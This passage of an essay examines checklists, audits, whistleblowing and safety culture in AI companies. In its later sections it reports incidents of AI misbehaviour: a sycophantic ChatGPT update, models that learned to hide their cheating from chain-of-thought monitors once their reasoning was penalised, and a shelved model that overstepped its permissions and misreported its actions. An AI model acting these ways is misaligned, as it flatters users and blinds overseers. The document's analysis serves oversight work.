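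The widest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Companies' use of guidelines, documentation and software tools grew over those years, but more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Few of the studies focused on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of what researchers know therefore comes from companies that build more ordinary systems.

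### Who answers, who reads and what can stop

| Tool | Who answers | Who reads the answers | What a bad answer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-paper checklist | The authors | Conference reviewers | Rarely anything, though a missing form can stop publication |
| Model documentation | The development team | Customers, other teams, the public | Nothing directly |
| Ethics or impact questionnaire | The product team, often its manager | The team itself, sometimes an adviser | Often unclear |
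| Pre-release review | Testers and the product team | Senior managers or a review board | The release, if those managers agree |
| Company safety framework | The company's own evaluators | Senior leaders | Training or release, under rules the company wrote |
| Outside rater's questionnaire | Company staff | The rater, then the public | Nothing directly, though a poor grade may embarrass the company |

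A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A company can still sell a badly flawed model after a team has written an honest card about it. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now count good documentation towards performance targets, which gives staff a reason to write it. Teams still struggle to keep the documents up to date when models change quickly, and often nobody is clearly responsible for them.

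Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, answer a checklist of questions, such as whether the paper discusses its limitations and whether the work could harm society. The organisers reject papers submitted without the checklist, but researchers may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, proposes a more searching form for researchers who want their work to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. They name the hazards their work addresses and describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick one box if their results depend on strong theoretical assumptions and another if their method relies heavily on human reliability. They also explain how the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities,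 and describe a way it could bring the danger on sooner. That last question calls for a security mindset, because researchers have to attack their own case. But they write the answer themselves, and the form doesn't require anyone to act on it.

### Can an AI system check the checklist?

The NeurIPS checklist for 2022 had 18 questions in five categories. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) used 16 of them to test whether GPT-4, then a leading AI model, could verify authors' answers. A graduate student worked out the correct answer for each paper, and GPT-4's answers matched the student's about 87% of the time. When the student didn't know the details well enough, they accepted the authors' own answer, so the test could miss the errors that an outsider finds hardest to spot.

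Before its 2024 deadline, NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant that reviewed their checklists. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers. Over 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or their checklist answers. Some resubmitted papers contained substantial changes. This is unusually direct evidence that a checklist, with an assistant's help, changed papers, but the authors were volunteers and the trial had no control group. The organisers also found that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, so someone still needs to check the work itself.

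### Forty-eight practitioners design a fairness checklist

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of what developers want from a checklist, though it describes the industry of several years ago. The researchers recruited 48 people from 12 technology companies who worked on systems for health care, finance, education and other fields. In 14 interviews, they asked how people dealt with unfair systems and showed them the surgical checklist as an example. While the interviews were under way, they drafted a fairness checklist from existing lists and earlier research. They then asked 38 people to criticise it in two rounds of workshops, 27 in all, and revised it after each round.

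Many participants said that fairness depended on individuals who happened to care about it. One engineer's team had no process, though someone would occasionally spot a problem and discuss it with colleagues. Another participant said there was no set time to object, so the only way to raise a concern was by "being this annoying squeaky wheel". Some wanted to push harder but feared for their careers. One had watched senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which was much easier for senior staff to say.

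Pressure to work fast made this worse. A software engineer whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule said, "I get paid to go fast." A product manager said that even when everyone in the room cared, teams under pressure first dropped whatever wasn't part of the official process.

Participants also described incentives that worked against fairness. Product managers had to improve measures such as revenue or the number of users, and fairness work rarely improved them. One participant thought the way companies rewarded managers encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing. Another suggested showing a vice-president a quarterly list of managers, each marked green, yellow or red for fairness. That might get a senior leader's attention, but it would also give managers a reason to mark themselves green.

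Even a brief statement from a leader could help a great deal. When one company's chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, a participant called the effect "magic", because someone in authority had now asked for the work. But the participant could only write a list of questions and hope that leaders would get a thousand people to use it. Stronger support had changed how one company handled accessibility, which means making products usable by disabled people. Its teams had once released products despite accessibility problems, but now "they definitely block shipping". This is the study's clearest example of a check that gained the power to stop a product, but it did not concern fairness.

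Participants in a study by Madaio and colleagues hoped a fairness checklist would give everyone a "big red button" to stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. They also worried that teams would fill it in superficially, as some had done with security checklists. The researchers therefore left out numerical thresholds and wrote items to start a discussion. For example, teams must "scrutinize" an idea for possible harm to different groups. This makes the list harder to game, but no answer automatically requires the team to stop. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch also lacked an automatic rule for stopping.

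Madaio and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so these people probably cared about fairness more than most developers do. Most of their comments about the checklist were predictions of how a team might use it. The researchers planned to try it with real teams, but their study contains no evidence that it changed a product.

### Who decides "go" or "no-go"?

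For their follow-up study, *The Articulation Work of Contextualizing an AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, including three who had used the fairness checklist. The checklist covers a product from the first idea to its operation after launch. Under the checklist, a team that finds a harm in user testing that it cannot reduce should record why and "consider aborting development". If the system later fails its fairness criteria and the team cannot fix it, the team should consider shutting it down.

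The word "consider" leaves the decision to whoever has authority, and participants often didn't know who that was. A product manager who had used the checklist asked whether a senior manager or someone with expertise in fairness would make the final "go" or "no-go" decision. The product manager wanted a trained adviser who could read the answers and tell the team if it had missed something. Most participants said they had no colleague with enough expertise to do this.

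The checklist seemed more useful for getting people to talk. A data science manager who had used a different ethics checklist said early discussions saved time later. When colleagues asked why a model included race or gender, team members could remind them that they needed those details to measure unequal effects. The manager warned that if a compliance officer made every project complete the checklist, people would treat it as "busywork". In the manager's view, it worked only among people who took part in good faith, and the manager did not know how to get a whole company to do that.

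Another participant wanted to add fairness questions to teams' existing privacy reviews, because staff were tired of reviews. This would use an established process, but reviewers who know privacy law may not recognise an unfair model. With only 13 interviews, mostly at large companies, the study can show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

### Toolkits and ticked boxes

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates whether a model treats groups differently, for example by making more errors about women than about men. It offers many measures, and developers have to choose the ones that suit their task. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 practitioners realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a hospital could use a model to predict which patients would be readmitted. Twenty already knew one of two popular toolkits.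 The other ten attempted one task, took a short tutorial on a toolkit and then attempted a second task.

Before the tutorial, these ten participants did not think about fairness without prompting. Afterwards, they discussed whether their model's results might be unfair and how much accuracy they would give up to improve them. But they had just learned from the tutorial that fairness mattered to the researchers, so the change may not have lasted once they were back at work.

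Twelve of the 30 practitioners (40%) also trusted the toolkit too much. They ran every available measure without asking what it meant, or declared a model acceptable because a few arbitrarily chosen scores looked good. They included six of the ten people new to fairness, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with a lot. Experience seems to help, although people who stay in the field may have been more critical from the start.

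Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits changed how much people thought about harms the toolkits didn't measure, or about questions such as whether to build the system at all. Some participants said they had learned more from the interviewer's questions than from the software. Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other fields tended to choose measures that suited the case. Some of the benefit of surgical checklists may likewise come from the conversation. These findings suggest that a company that bought a toolkit but skipped the conversation could get little from it except reassuring scores.

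### The risk of being the person who objects

Companies rely less on volunteers for responsible AI work than they did in 2020. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that this work is now part of many practitioners' formal duties. These practitioners have a reason to raise problems, but they may not have the power to get them fixed.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of people who work on AI ethics, describes companies whose policies had little connection to what their teams did. Ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and personal charisma because they had no formal authority over products. They often took a high personal risk by pressing a concern, which could be especially serious for people from marginalised backgrounds. An ethics questionnaire does not remove that risk if the person who fills it in still has to win the argument alone.

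*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, found that 25% did not feel able to intervene when they noticed an ethical problem in their employer's software. Another 19% were unsure whether senior colleagues would consider their concerns. The survey covered software in general and measured how people felt, not how often they spoke up. Earlier research it cites found that people whose concerns were dismissed sometimes recast them as financial risks to the company or put less effort into their work. Leaders who look only at completed forms would not notice the people who have given up.

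### Company frameworks and outside scrutiny

A company safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's early framework covered cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and models acting on their own. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) discusses that framework in arguing for stronger checks. In principle, a framework has more power than an ethics questionnaire because a test result can stop a release. But the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means.

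*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 of the 92 invited responded. 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release and let third parties audit their models. Staff at AI companies were more supportive on average than academics. The researchers suspected that the abstract wording made agreement easier, which seems right, because it is easier to support a risk assessment before anyone says which result would delay a product.

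Manheim and colleagues warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", in which a company appears safe without changing much. They want auditors to examine both the finished model and how the company works. In US aviation, for example, safety assessments include employees' views of their own safety culture. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues similarly propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors interview staff, read governance records and examine how companies make safety decisions. They warn that an audit could become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often, and they want its conclusions to lapse when an important assumption stops being true.

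The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. Their argument that companies shouldn't assess themselves is still sound, as self-assessment in health care and defence contracting showed.

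Outside raters have less access than auditors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*, using public information and a questionnaire about matters such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing. The best overall grade in the summer 2025 edition was a C+. The grades let the public compare companies, and being asked about an unpublished policy may push a company to publish it. But a company can decline to answer, and the institute cannot delay a model release, whatever the answers.

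### Rules that cover culture

Some official rules now cover how staff behave as well as which documents a company keeps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a measure to promote "a healthy risk culture". It applies to developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter. The suggested signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking, and an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

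Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can do so to show that they comply with legal duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties in August 2026. A staff survey is better evidence of culture than a policy document, though some staff won't answer candidly. The code's question about whether a company acts on internal reports is harder to answer with good impressions alone.

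In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to have policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset". The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not specify how much critical thinking is enough. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adapted the framework to their own work, but this does not show that it improved their decisions.

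Whistleblower laws protect people who speak up when a company's culture does not. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

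Legal pressure can bring money and staff to safety work, sometimes before a rule takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used the prospect of regulation to persuade their leaders. But in finance, human resources and health care, companies that made fairness testing a formal requirement rarely provided enough support or expert staff to do it properly. Deng and colleagues also cite legal research which found that courts in workplace discrimination cases accepted a firm's procedures as evidence of good conduct even when little had changed. A company could treat a rule on safety culture the same way, by running an annual survey and filing the results.

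### How much evidence is there of changed decisions?

Very little of the research could detect whether a checklist or questionnaire changed a decision. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a form frustrates people, but they are much weaker evidence that the form changed the product, because people have to imagine what they would have done without it.

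Most of the favourable evidence concerns what people noticed when using these tools. In one study, practitioners said a Google design guide helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked. People new to fairness toolkits began to weigh fairness against accuracy, and some NeurIPS authors rewrote parts of their papers. None of these results shows a bad answer on a form leading to the delay or cancellation of a commercial product's release.

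Checklists may change decisions without the public learning of it, because companies have reasons to keep abandoned products secret and outside researchers have trouble getting in. A form may also have an early effect that nobody sees, as when a manager drops a risky feature because they expect a difficult question. But a company that delays a release after a review might have delayed it anyway, since its engineers could already have known about the problem.

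A company could find out whether a form changes decisions by recording what each team planned to do before filling it in and what it did afterwards. To learn whether the power to delay a release matters, the company could give every team the same questions and randomly assign some teams a reviewer with that power. If those teams changed their plans more often, and for problems that independent testers agreed were serious, the reviewer's power would be the likely reason. If the other teams changed their plans just as often, the questions alone might be enough.

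## What do failures inside AI companies show about these conditions?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt something was off, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a new model after it did poorly in safety tests. In several of the best-documented episodes at AI companies, there had already been a warning, and the outcome depended on whether the company had decided in advance what a warning could stop. In others, a routine check would probably have found the fault, but nobody was clearly responsible for doing it. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves, so the episodes are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

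### Testers who thought the model felt off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Automated tests covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talked to each new version in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

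The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a serious fault in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it and no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI trusted the quantitative results over the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

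OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on such a test, so including more users would not have fixed this weakness.

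The testers did speak up, so a lack of psychological safety is not an obvious explanation. Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, they had a doubt they could not prove. Hindsight makes OpenAI's decision look easier than it was, though. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is:

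(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

With these invented figures, five out of six doubts would be false alarms. A doubt would therefore be a poor reason to cancel an update, but it would justify spending a few more days finding out what was bothering the testers.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy. It also said it would now treat problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Its tests for these two problems had mostly been used to track progress and could not block a launch. The change gave testers a formal standing they had lacked, but it left open how strong their doubts must be to stop a launch.

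### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating. They usually try to hide the chain of thought from whatever scores the model's work during training, because a model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to keep cheating without writing it down.

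Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any model Google released. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

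Suppose the model had cheated 100 times on a set of tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. After a 26% rise, it would cheat 126 times, about 46 of them silently. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning could have concluded that cheating had fallen, even though silent cheats had quadrupled. Hospitals that penalise nurses for leaving checklist boxes blank also risk records that hide a growing problem.

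Google also had a comparison, which most of these episodes lack. In a similar run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run.

Other companies made the same mistake in models they did release. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reviews Anthropic's disclosures. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) The scoring had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also noticed a separate, much smaller error affecting Opus 4.6.

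Redwood argues that somebody could have caught the larger error by looking at 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

The smaller error affected fewer than one example in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. An inspector would need to check about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of finding it. For faults that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test in which engineers change only the reasoning and see whether the score changes.

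Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch such errors reliably would have taken one or two people a couple of weeks. Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but it guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A routine checklist item might well have prevented this.

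But a checklist item helps only once the organisation has decided that the step matters. An earlier model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. An inspector who found the exposure might have had no reason to report it. Redwood accepts that readable reasoning was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, and does not think these errors are typical of its safety work. The recurrence is still a bad sign. Any company can make one such error, but it should then look for others, and Anthropic either did not look or did not look widely enough.

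In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built an automatic detector for such errors, run it on past training and found several affected models. The faulty scoring applied to about 1.5% of training attempts for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Until OpenAI had the detector, it looked better than Anthropic, even to specialists, because nobody had found its errors.

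### The change to Grok's instructions

xAI, a company owned by Elon Musk, had a process for reviewing changes to its chatbot's instructions, but it says somebody bypassed that process in May 2025. The chatbot, Grok, replies to people on the social network X. On 14 May it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said on X the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policy.

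Users spotted the fault because Grok's replies were public and plainly strange. They might have missed a subtler change. The company promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the instructions.

It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. By May, then, the company knew that one person could alter Grok's public answers, yet employees could still skip its review. A technical block, like the throttle mechanism that should have stopped the Bedford jet, would have been a stronger safeguard.

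The new measures did not prevent another serious failure. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI traced this to a change in other code that was live for 16 hours and made the chatbot echo extremist posts by X users. Someone with a security mindset would have asked in May what else could change Grok's behaviour without anyone reviewing it.

The official explanation in May also suited the company because it blamed one unnamed person. Outsiders could not check who made the change or whether a manager knew. Publishing the instructions at least lets them verify one part of the account in future.

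### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model expected to power ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex, from October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its actions. A model that oversteps its permissions is harder to supervise if it also misreports what it did.

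Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Among these episodes, this is the clearest case of a company keeping to a standard, because leaders listened to staff and postponed a planned release.

In 2025, OpenAI mostly treated a bad result for deception as something to track. It then promised to let such results block a launch, and in 2026 they did. The new rule may well have helped, but comparing the two decisions gives only one case on each side, and a lot else had changed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced stronger safeguards after a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was also early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety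 framework. A company under that much scrutiny might have held back a worrying model even without the 2025 promise.

The GPT-4o decision was also harder than the Astra one. The people who doubted the GPT-4o update had only an impression to set against good scores, while Astra's scores were bad. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would do today if its tests looked fine but a few experienced testers were uneasy, the situation it handled badly in 2025.

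Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a clear standard and makes a gradual decline harder to miss, but it doesn't show whether the predecessor was safe enough. The delay was also short. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter that month. The short delay is no criticism of OpenAI if it fixed the faults, but the decision to delay would be stronger evidence of a firm standard if the company had lost more by it.

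Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But he argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. If OpenAI's leaders had chosen to release Astra anyway, the researchers who objected would have had to look for help outside the company.

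### What departing staff had to sign

Whether staff will take that step depends partly on what they think they would lose. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, had refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

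OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents carrying his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises.

Even if Altman was right that nobody lost equity, the threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet. Staff trust leaders based on how they expect them to respond, and they form that expectation from what they have seen and signed. Former employees are also an unusually important source of warnings, because they know how the company works and no longer depend on it for promotion.

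The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked companies to support open criticism and to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories were hardly typical employees, but the letter shows that some staff worried about risk did not trust the existing channels.

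In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and gives staff a hotline they can use anonymously. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only AI company it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI also had the best-known scandal of these companies, which may be why it became the most open about its rules. A published policy lets staff and outsiders hold a company to what it promised, but it is weak evidence of trust unless the company also reveals how many people used the channel and what happened to their concerns.

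In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The rise from 13 signatures to more than 1,100 in two years makes employees look much more willing to speak.

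The letters had different aims, however. The 2024 signatories criticised how their employers treated dissent. Those in 2026 asked the government for an industry-wide policy, and within weeks OpenAI itself was calling for a slower pace. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues is also much safer than telling one's manager that next month's launch should not go ahead. A large petition can therefore show that many employees are worried about the industry without showing much about whether they can stop a mistake in their own team.

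### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

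OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a launch cannot change the decision to launch.

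The bank comparison also makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas these evaluators are there because the company invited them. They can embarrass the company over a bad decision, but the agreements do not give them the power to prevent it.

An earlier outside review illustrates a real problem that better access could still solve. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses a draft that OpenAI showed Redwood's staff before publishing its findings on the exposed reasoning. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, training in which a model's score shapes its later behaviour.) OpenAI argued that the error had probably done little damage, because exposing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores and a standard measure of how well the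 reasoning revealed the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. But the tests could have missed a small effect confined to rare cases. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the scoring had penalised only those attempts, training might have taught it to stop mentioning the goal without changing the overall measure. Whether such weak pressure could matter depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

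OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its article. The reviewer still wrote that the published evidence would not convince someone who assumed the company was reporting selectively. An evaluator with an employee's access could look up the missing figure and say whether the argument holds. If the company redacted the figure, readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is better than having to trust the company's.

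Embedded evaluators could also see the checks that worked. A failure like Grok's is public, but when a tester persuades a colleague to fix a fault before launch, there is usually nothing to report. A company can keep both failures and successful checks private, and it has more reason to hide some than others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI deserve credit for disclosing errors that outsiders would probably never have found. But the most open companies therefore supply most of the evidence against themselves, so counting published failures would be a bad way to rank safety cultures.

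There is currently nothing to compare these episodes with. An evaluator who spent a year at a company could count how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many launches went ahead over an objection. With the same counts from several companies, researchers could begin to see whether companies where people speak up and leaders respond have fewer serious failures.

Staff surveys would also help. The EU's code of practice suggests anonymous ones, but no frontier AI developer appears to have published results from a survey like those air traffic organisations use. Asking people whether they feel comfortable raising concerns would be a start. It would be more useful to ask whether they had doubts about the last launch they worked on, whom they told and what happened next, because an evaluator could check those answers against the company's records.

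## How far do lessons from hospitals and aviation carry over to AI teams?

Hospital and airline experience is a good guide to routine work in an AI company, such as confirming that a training run is set up correctly. It is a much weaker guide to deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release, because nobody has a long record of similar decisions to learn from. Even hospitals, which have borrowed methods from aviation and nuclear power since the late 1990s, have little proof that these methods prevent serious harm. AI companies' work leaves unusually detailed records, so they could test the methods on their own teams before a disaster happens.

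### Did older industries face the same obstacles?

David Manheim argues in *Safety culture for AI is important* that audits and standards help only where people already care about safety, and turn into box-ticking elsewhere. He expects a safety culture to be hard to build in AI because people disagree about the risks, the harms are rare or fall on others, and safety routines suit today's hazards better than future ones.

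AI researchers disagree about which risks matter most. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of AI safety papers published up to November 2023, very few of which dealt explicitly with human extinction. Some researchers consider extinction the most important risk, while Kroll and colleagues think that talk of hypothetical future AI draws attention away from real systems. Hospitals had an easier start, since everyone agrees that leaving a sponge inside a patient is bad. But doctors disagreed about which harms they could prevent, and Michigan's leaders had to persuade them that catheter infections were not inevitable.

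People at an AI company can agree on many checks even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. An engineer who fears that AI will cause human extinction and a colleague who thinks this is science fiction can both insist that nobody changes a chatbot's instructions without review. They will find it much harder to agree on how long to delay a profitable launch over a danger that only one of them believes in.

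Manheim's point about who gets hurt also applies to hospitals, because surgeons don't share their patients' risk, while pilots are on board when their aircraft crashes. But surgeons meet their patients and often hear about an infection within weeks. An AI developer may never learn that a flattering chatbot encouraged a user to do something reckless.

Rare harms also give people little reason to change. Manheim's longer paper traces safety culture to the reforms that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A reader who commented on his article concluded that industries adopt a safety mindset only after a loss, usually of life, but could find no deaths attributed to Three Mile Island. A bad scare and public pressure may therefore be enough to prompt change. AI companies can't count on a harmless warning, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*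 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn by trial and error.

Older industries also had trouble anticipating hazards. Pilots say that checklists are "written in blood", because an accident usually comes before the item that would have prevented it. But new technology often fails in familiar ways. The Boeing Model 299, an advanced prototype, crashed with a control lock still engaged, though its crew knew the plane had one. A checklist based on past errors would also catch many faults in training a new AI model, but it can't cover an ability that no model has had before.

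### The organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers look for lessons in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts did the early work, studying an electricity grid, air traffic control and flights from US Navy aircraft carriers. Later researchers summarised the practices of such organisations in five principles. The organisations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from errors, and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

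*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers should adopt similar habits. These habits seem sensible, but the organisations that inspired them differ from AI companies in ways that may explain those organisations' success.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make this criticism in detail in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The organisations in the original studies used stable technology that they understood almost completely. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake before it matters.

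Safety also rarely conflicted with these organisations' other goals. The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather and lose little by it. NASA, by contrast, was under pressure to launch the space shuttle, and more than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components had waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. A frontier AI developer is much more like NASA than like a peacetime carrier, because it works with technology it only partly understands and loses money when it waits.

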